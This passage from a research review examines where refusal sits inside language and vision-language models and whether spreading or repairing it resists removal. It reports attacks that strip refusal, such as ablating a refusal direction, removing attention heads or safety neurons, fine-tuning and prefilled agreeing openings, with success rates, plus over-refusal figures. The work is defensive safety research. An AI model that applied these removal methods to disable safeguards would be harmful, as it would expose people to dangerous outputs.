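Freezing weights helped preserve refusal when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples, but hardly at all with 50 or more, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. Alternatively, the frozen weights might still work but no longer receive the signal that triggers refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* later reported a similar failure when researchers froze whole layers and trained the model on harmful examples.

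The concentration of refusal is therefore one weakness among several. Fine-tuning can adjust many weights at once and doesn't require knowing where refusal is, so it could remove refusal even if no small part of the model were critical. As Wei and colleagues note, some providers let customers fine-tune closed models through an interface, which exposes those models to fine-tuning attacks but not to direct ablation.

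### Spreading refusal over more attention heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to make refusal less concentrated. For each request, they first ranked the heads of four chat models by how much each wrote along the refusal direction, then removed the highest-ranked ones. Llama 3 8B began to give detailed harmful answers with 50 heads removed, about 5% of its total. This is many more than the one to five heads in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

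The researchers then trained each model on its own responses to 256 harmful requests while randomly switching off half the heads. They doubled the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. On harmless requests, they left all heads on.

Randomly dropping heads during training favors spreading refusal across many of them. Suppose a model refuses when the total along the refusal direction is above 3, and training drops each head half the time and doubles the output of those that remain. If one head writes 5, the total during training is either 10 or 0, and refusal fails half the time. If ten heads write 0.5 each, the remaining heads write 1 each, and the total exceeds 3 whenever at least four remain. That happens about 83% of the time, so the model makes fewer errors when more heads contribute to refusal.

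After training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. The models also resisted four jailbreak methods much better:

| Model | Harmful answers under attack, before | Harmful answers under attack, after | Over-refusal, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% → 81.1% | 46.4 → 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% → 60.2% | 65.0 → 63.8 |
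| Qwen 7B | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% → 54.2% | 54.2 → 53.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% | 14.5% → 13.3% | 69.9 → 70.0 |

Over-refusal, measured on the hard part of OR-Bench, hardly changed, and the largest loss on seven benchmarks of general ability was 2.5 points. Huang and colleagues do not report a version trained on the same data with all heads on, so the extra refusal training might explain part of the improvement.

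They also computed a new refusal direction for each trained model and used it to rank the heads, but they did not test what happens when that direction is ablated at every layer. Even if more heads now write along the direction, ablating it may still remove refusal.

### How post-training affects concentration

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the training method determines how refusal is organized. They trained three base models in three ways: by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning about safety, and by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. Each cell of the table gives the share of 2,000 jailbreak requests that received harmful answers, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

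| Model | Supervised | With reasoning | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

The researchers then copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to see which components affected refusal. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, while MLPs mattered more after the other two kinds of training. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect after all three. In Gemma, supervised and preference training spread the effect fairly evenly over the components tested, while training with reasoning spread it unevenly.

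The Gemma results are a problem for the argument from concentration. Refusal was evenly spread in two versions of the model, but the supervised version gave harmful answers to 44.2% of the jailbreak requests and the preference-trained version to 3.4%, the worst and best results for that model. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the supervised version's weakness partly to concentration in attention heads, which is hard to reconcile with their own description of its circuit as evenly spread. An even spread evidently does not guarantee resistance to jailbreaks, though preference training also used a different set of prompts.

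How well a model withstood steering depended heavily on its base model. Strong steering toward refusal reduced the accuracy of all three Llama versions on a set of MMLU questions from between 28.5 and 35.5% to between 0 and 4%, while Gemma's accuracy remained stable. Adding a large vector is different from ablating a direction, so the Llama result doesn't show that its refusal is hard to remove without damaging the model. Du and colleagues had nearly eliminated refusal in another chat version of Llama-3.1-8B by ablation.

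Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method they tested produced refusal that was all three of spread out, separable from general ability and correctable through small edits. In open models, these aims partly conflict. If refusal is separable from general ability, removing it does little damage to that ability, and if a small edit can correct excessive refusal, a similar edit may also remove justified refusal.

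The wording of refusals in the training data may also matter. In a case study of a small OLMo 2 model, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links repetitive refusal openings to changes concentrated in a few directions. More varied openings raised a measure called the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Here the σ values are the sizes of the changes along perpendicular directions, with the largest first. The stable rank is 1 if all the change lies along one direction and 4 if it is divided equally among four. Refusal was harder to remove by ablation from models with more varied openings.

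### Attacks that the training did not include

A model trained to withstand one kind of removal may still fail against another. Coalson and Hong trained Llama 3 8B for redundancy over ten rounds. In each round, they found a refusal direction, ablated it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Ablating all ten directions after training raised the share of harmful answers only from 0 to 1%. In a comparison version trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, the share rose to 97%. Training can evidently create backups for refusal, which studies of ordinary models had not clearly found.

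Spreading refusal over directions gave less protection against attacks that differed more from those targeted in training. Coalson and Hong used gradient descent to find a new direction in the trained Llama model. Ablating it produced harmful answers to 17% of requests, compared with 93% in the original model. They also removed safety neurons, which the training had not targeted. In three of four original models, this stopped at least 85% of refusals with less than an 8% loss of accuracy. Stopping as many refusals in the trained versions generally reduced accuracy by about 19%.

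The training failed most clearly when answers already began with a few words of agreement. In this test, it lowered the average rate of harmful answers across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama 3 8B, which had kept refusing without its ten directions, still gave harmful answers in 83.5 to 87.5% of cases. Its backup mechanisms may work mainly at the start of an answer, when refusal is determined.

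Over-refusal also increased. The share of harmless XSTest requests the models answered fell from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B. The problem may be worse than these figures suggest, because the training included other requests from XSTest.

Gao and colleagues spread refusal over neurons in a similar way. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly identified the neurons that best predicted harm, switched them off, and trained the model to refuse without them. When an attack removed safety neurons, three models trained this way gave harmful answers 2–4% of the time, compared with 81–89% without the training. With an earlier defense that protects a fixed set of neurons, the rate was 21–28%. When their method used a fixed set instead of updating it, the rate for Llama rose from 4% to 29%.

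Gao and colleagues report that the defense also withstood attackers who knew how it worked and removed neurons in several rounds or searched for them with nonlinear models. These attacks are stronger than those used in training, but they still target neurons. The method trains every refusal toward one fixed sentence, which, if Labunets is right, could concentrate refusal in a few directions even while spreading it over more neurons. Gao and colleagues mainly measure harmful answers and accuracy on the fine-tuning task, which do not show whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

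Their mathematical guarantee gives little extra reassurance. It sets the probability that an attack exploits the safety neurons at

P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

where s is the number of neurons available to the attacker and α the chance of exploiting each one. The defense lowers P in the proof because the neurons switched off in training no longer count as available, although the released model still uses them. The formula also assumes that exploiting any one neuron is enough. If α is 0.1, spreading refusal from 10 neurons to 20 would then raise P from 65% to 88%. With true backups, an attacker would have to disable all of them, and more neurons would make the attack harder.

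The attacks in these defense studies use prompts or prepared openings, or target directions, heads or neurons. None of them further fine-tunes the protected model, the method that defeated freezing in 2024. The studies therefore provide evidence that spread-out refusal survives ablation, but they don't test whether it survives retraining.

### Damage to a shared backbone

If text, images and speech rely on one refusal mechanism in the backbone, damaging it should weaken refusal in all three. Foo and Lee weakened refusal of speech with interventions found using text, and Li and colleagues did the same for images. Both teams intervened on finished multimodal models, so they did not test what happens when a developer attaches a front end to a language model that has already lost its refusal. Later training could restore some of it.

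Gao and colleagues applied their defense to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then removed neurons and tested the model on harmful requests converted to images and on sexual images. They report fewer harmful answers than with any of the other defenses, and no loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task. But they also used image versions of the requests in training, so the experiment does not show whether spreading refusal by training on text alone would protect it for images. A direct test would be to train the backbone only on text, remove the same neurons or direction each time, and compare refusal of matched requests in text, images and speech.

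## Whether knowing the location helps to repair refusal

Research on facts gives a reason to doubt that finding where a model produces refusal helps to repair it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts, like "Paris is located in France", that the language model GPT-J completes correctly. To trace each fact, they added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs at a few neighboring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

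Next, they edited the MLP weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

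Part of the reason is that the average success score for editing was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But if an edit works almost anywhere, its success at one site is poor evidence that the site is special.

Repairing refusal is harder than overwriting a fact, because the model must refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Knowing where refusal is located could still help with this, or help preserve other abilities. To find out, researchers need to compare a repair at that location with an edit of the same size elsewhere in the model. The comparison of MMAligner with ordinary fine-tuning did not do this.

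### Steering images and video with a direction from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* presents MARS, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model along a refusal direction computed from text. Because images of all kinds can lean toward refusal, the researchers first run the model on 128 randomly colored images and average its states. They subtract this average, μ, from the state h on a new input, which removes much of what images have in common. They then steer by the rule

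h′ = h + ρr if (h − μ)·r > 0, and h′ = h otherwise

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The step size ρ is the distance from h − μ to the nearer of two averages, one for refused text and one for accepted text.

The researchers limit the step in this way to keep the state in the region that text inputs produce. Suppose r is (1, 0), the accepted average is (−4, 0), the refused average is (4, 0), and h − μ is (1, 4). The nearer average is 5 away, so the method moves the state 5 units along r to (6, 4), which is farther along r than the refused average. The limit prevents very large steps but does not guarantee that the state ends up near either average.

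They score each layer using text, based on how closely the direction resembles one computed from other prompts, how well the two averages classify new prompts, and how clearly harmless prompts fall on the harmless side. They then steer at the layer with the highest total score.

The table shows how often five models refused to caption unsafe and safe images, as measured by keywords.

| Model | Unsafe images, original → MARS | Safe images, original → MARS | Without re-centering, unsafe / safe |
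|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.4% / 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 97.1% / 99.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 72.8% / 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 97.9% / 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 66.4% / 5.3% |

Re-centering helped most models distinguish unsafe images from safe ones. In Molmo2, it raised d′ from −0.5 to 1.9. Qwen3-VL was the exception. Its d′ fell from 3.1 to 2.8, so re-centering mainly made refusal less likely for both kinds of image.

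The closest test of location was dropping one of the three layer scores, which sometimes changed the chosen layer. In Molmo2, one alternative layer lowered refusal of unsafe images from 68.1% to 12.3%. In InternVL3.5, with an alternative layer, the model refused 96.3% of unsafe images and 21.5% of safe ones, separating the two better than with the original layer (a d′ of 2.6 against 1.8). The choice of layer matters, but the text-based scores do not always pick the best one.

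### Editing a circuit in the weights

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, repair refusal by changing the model's weights. They worked with five categories of request: crime, hate, sexual content, health advice and legal opinions. The last two are not necessarily harmful, so whether a model should refuse them is partly a policy choice.

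To find a circuit for a category, the researchers ran the model on each request twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of an answer. They estimated how much each MLP output channel contributed to the difference in the next-token prediction, and kept the top 15 or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's parameters. They then trained one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, changing only the circuit, and calculated

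θ′ = θ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ stands for the original weights, θ₊ and θ₋ for those of the refusing and complying copies, and α for the strength of the edit. The subtraction cancels changes that both kinds of training produce.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for different categories overlapped heavily. Their average Jaccard index, the number of channels in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, was 0.571, which means that two circuits shared about 73% of their channels. Two random sets that each contain 20% of the channels would have an index of about 0.11, because they would share 4% of all channels and together cover 36%.

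Kasliwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. But they used the same collection of openings for all five categories, so channels that respond to the wording of a refusal could appear in every circuit, regardless of the type of harm. The search in *SafeNexus* had a similar problem with its shared instruction.

As a control, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the same number of lowest-ranked channels, with the same training data and strength. They also compared the method with edits to all MLP output channels and, in Gemma, to all the main weight matrices. The table shows averages over the five categories.

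| Edited part | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful / harmless refused | d′ | Gemma-3-4B: harmful / harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 1.2% | 1.4 | 22.6% / 0.4% | 1.6 |
| Circuit | 65.0% / 5.6% | 2.1 | 69.0% / 5.6% | 2.3 |
| Lowest-ranked channels | 44.7% / 1.3% | 2.1 | 65.4% / 8.2% | 2.1 |
| All MLP output channels | 65.0% / 8.3% | 2.0 | 65.9% / 5.2% | 2.2 |
| All main weight matrices (α = 1) | – | – | 64.8% / 2.8% | 2.4 |

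Editing the lowest-ranked channels produced over 90% of the increase in refusal of the target requests that editing the circuit did in Gemma, and about half in Llama. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the method works because of the choice of channels. However, the edits hardly differed in d′, so the circuit's main advantage in Llama was a larger shift toward refusal at the same strength. The researchers had tuned that strength for the circuit, so the lowest-ranked channels might have done better with a strength tuned for them.

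The unrestricted edit also looks better here than in the paper's main comparison, which uses a strength of 1.5. After the edit for health advice, Gemma refused 40% of harmless requests at that strength, but 4% at a strength of 1. At a strength of 1, the unrestricted edit's average d′ across the categories was also as high as the circuit's.

The training method seems to have mattered more than the location. When the researchers trained all of Gemma's main weight matrices on refusal alone, without subtracting a copy that complies, the model refused between 19% and 91% of harmless requests, depending on the category.

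### Tuning safety neurons

Shi and colleagues also tried a repair in their study of multilingual vision models. After finding safety neurons, they trained only those neurons' weights, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on safe answers in ten languages. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used safe answers in English only. They tuned neurons that English shared with at least one other language and that mattered both when the picture carried most of the risk and when the text did.

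Both studies also tuned an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over ten languages. The figure for image-dominant risk comes first, followed by the figure for text-dominant risk.

| Model and training language | Original | Random neurons | Safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ten languages | 30.7% / 19.6% | 7.7% / 7.3% | 6.2% / 5.5% |
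| Qwen3-VL-8B, English | 30.7% / 19.6% | 19.3% / 12.4% | 10.0% / 6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, English | 23.6% / 16.2% | 12.4% / 9.0% | 5.7% / 2.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, English | 30.1% / 29.3% | 17.7% / 14.5% | 4.9% / 5.6% |

With training data in ten languages, random neurons achieved 94% of the improvement for image-dominant risk and 87% for text-dominant risk. These results contradict the researchers' description of the safety neurons as "irreplaceable" targets. With English training data, random neurons achieved only about half to two thirds of the improvement. Shared neurons may help the model apply what it learns in English to other languages, which matters less when the training data already cover those languages. However, the two studies also selected neurons differently and used different training settings, so the training language may not explain the whole difference.

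The English-only result is the best evidence here that knowing the location helps. Updating only the selected neurons also worked better than full fine-tuning, which left Qwen3-VL-8B with 17.7% unsafe answers for image-dominant risk and 9.3% for text-dominant risk. Restricting the update can evidently help the repair carry over, and choosing the neurons carefully helps further.

Neuron tuning seems to need a set of target neurons, but Li and colleagues found no image neurons that work across datasets. The larger sets in both tuning studies come from requests that combine pictures with text, so they do not provide such image neurons.

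Training made Qwen3-VL-8B respond much more safely to image-dominant requests even when it changed randomly chosen neurons, which suggests that a repair may not need a compact set of image neurons. If a model has no compact set for harmful pictures, training can presumably build the missing response in other neurons, but searching for existing safety neurons then gives little guidance on which ones to train.

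Tuning text neurons also helped with pictures, though less. In the ten-language study, tuning neurons identified using text-dominant risk reduced the rate of unsafe answers to image-dominant requests by 45% relative to the original rate. Tuning random neurons reduced it by 75% in the main experiment, but the two tests may have used different training data.

### Steering before the refusal layers

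Xiao and colleagues built a repair on their finding about layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B. At each layer, they took the model's average state on openly harmful text that it refused and subtracted its average state on risky picture-and-text requests that it answered. They chose the layer where adding this difference raised the refusal score on risky requests the most relative to harmless ones. Adding the differences at many of the later refusal layers (mainly 19 to 30) also made the model more inclined to refuse, but the effect was less specific to risky requests.

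They next adjusted the added vector v through training, with the model frozen, to minimize

L = λ₁ max(0, E₀ − E) + λ₂E(harmless) + λ₃ max(0, R₀ − R) + λ₄D(harmless)

E is how much v changes the state at a later refusal layer, R is the refusal score with v added, and D is how much v changes the next-token probabilities. The first and third terms use risky requests and penalize v if it has less effect than the original vector, whose effects are E₀ and R₀. The second and fourth terms penalize changes on harmless requests.

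On SIUO, a benchmark of requests that become risky only when text and picture are combined, unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model did not simply refuse more. On the HoliSafe benchmark, the rate of unsafe answers to harmless text paired with harmless pictures, which ShiftDC had raised, fell to 19.4%.

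Harmful pictures with harmless text remained difficult. Unsafe answers fell from 34.1% to 1.5% on VLSBench, which had supplied the risky training examples, but only from 92.5% to 64.5% on HoliSafe. In another model, LLaVA-OneVision, the HoliSafe rate stayed above 90%. The repair therefore seems to depend partly on features of VLSBench that do not carry over to other harmful pictures.

The original vector produced most of the gain without any training, lowering Qwen's unsafe rate on SIUO to 25.1%. In Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the rate further than the trained vector did (to 11.4%, compared with 23.4%), but the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, fell from 62.8 to 56.0. With the trained vector, the score was 62.3, though the harmless training examples came from MM-Vet.

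The evidence for this location is limited. The researchers chose the layer using the same first-token score they used to compare layers, and the vectors at different layers may differ in length, which affects how strongly they steer the model. The main results on full answers cover only the selected layer. Training a vector of the same length at other layers would provide the missing comparison.

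### Costs and unseen attacks

The table compares what each repair requires and how it performs in one test on material not used for training. Where possible, the figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B. The circuit's results are averages over the edits for the five categories.

| Repair | Harmless requests refused | General ability | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | MMMU: 50.8 → 50.8 | Video jailbreaks refused: 28.8% → 88.2% |
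| Circuit edit, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% → 5.6% | IFEval: 73.9 → 70.1 | WildJailbreak requests refused: 32.0% → 78.3% |
| Neurons tuned in ten languages, Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.8% → 7.3% | MM-Vet: 66.6 → 67.5 | Unsafe answers, FigStep: 6.4% → 0.8% |
| Neurons tuned in English, Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.9% → 6.4% | MMMU: 50.9 → 51.1 | Unsafe answers, FigStep: 7.2% → 0.6% |
| Steering before refusal layers, Qwen3-VL-8B | Not reported | MME: 2,390 → 2,389 | Unsafe answers, FigStep: 28.6% → 8.2% |

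These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the studies must have prompted or scored the model differently. On FigStep, which shows harmful instructions as text in an image, the unrepaired Qwen3-VL-8B gave unsafe answers to anywhere from 6.4% to 28.6% of requests, depending on the study.

The side effects also vary by model. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe images, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. After English-only tuning, Gemma-3-4B refused 20 of 218 harmless MM-Vet questions, up from 4.

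Most of the tests on harmless inputs use ordinary questions or pictures, which are less likely to expose over-refusal than harmless requests that sound dangerous. The ten-language study did test such requests with XSTest, and the share that Qwen3-VL-8B answered fell from 100% to 98%. MARS in particular needs a similar test, because its steering depends on how far an input already leans toward refusal.

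Limiting an update to a few neurons seems to protect other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning in ten languages lowered LLaVA-OneVision's MM-Vet score from 47.1 to 30.0, while tuning only its safety neurons raised it to 51.0. But the researchers report no ability scores after tuning random neurons, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from choosing safety neurons.

Ten-language tuning also protected models against some stronger attacks, reducing the success rate of attacks with optimized text or images from 10–13% to 0.2–4%. The researchers do not report results against these attacks for models with tuned random neurons, so it is unclear whether knowing the location helped. The best evidence that it can help on unseen inputs comes from English-only tuning. Tuning the safety neurons worked clearly better than tuning random ones on a test set in which nine of the ten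 languages were absent from the tuning data.

A compact repair might be easier to remove from an open model, whereas training that spreads refusal over many heads aims to make refusal harder to remove. Kasliwal and colleagues leave attacks designed against their edited models to future work. They plan to restrict access to the circuit maps and the weight differences, because these could help someone suppress refusal.
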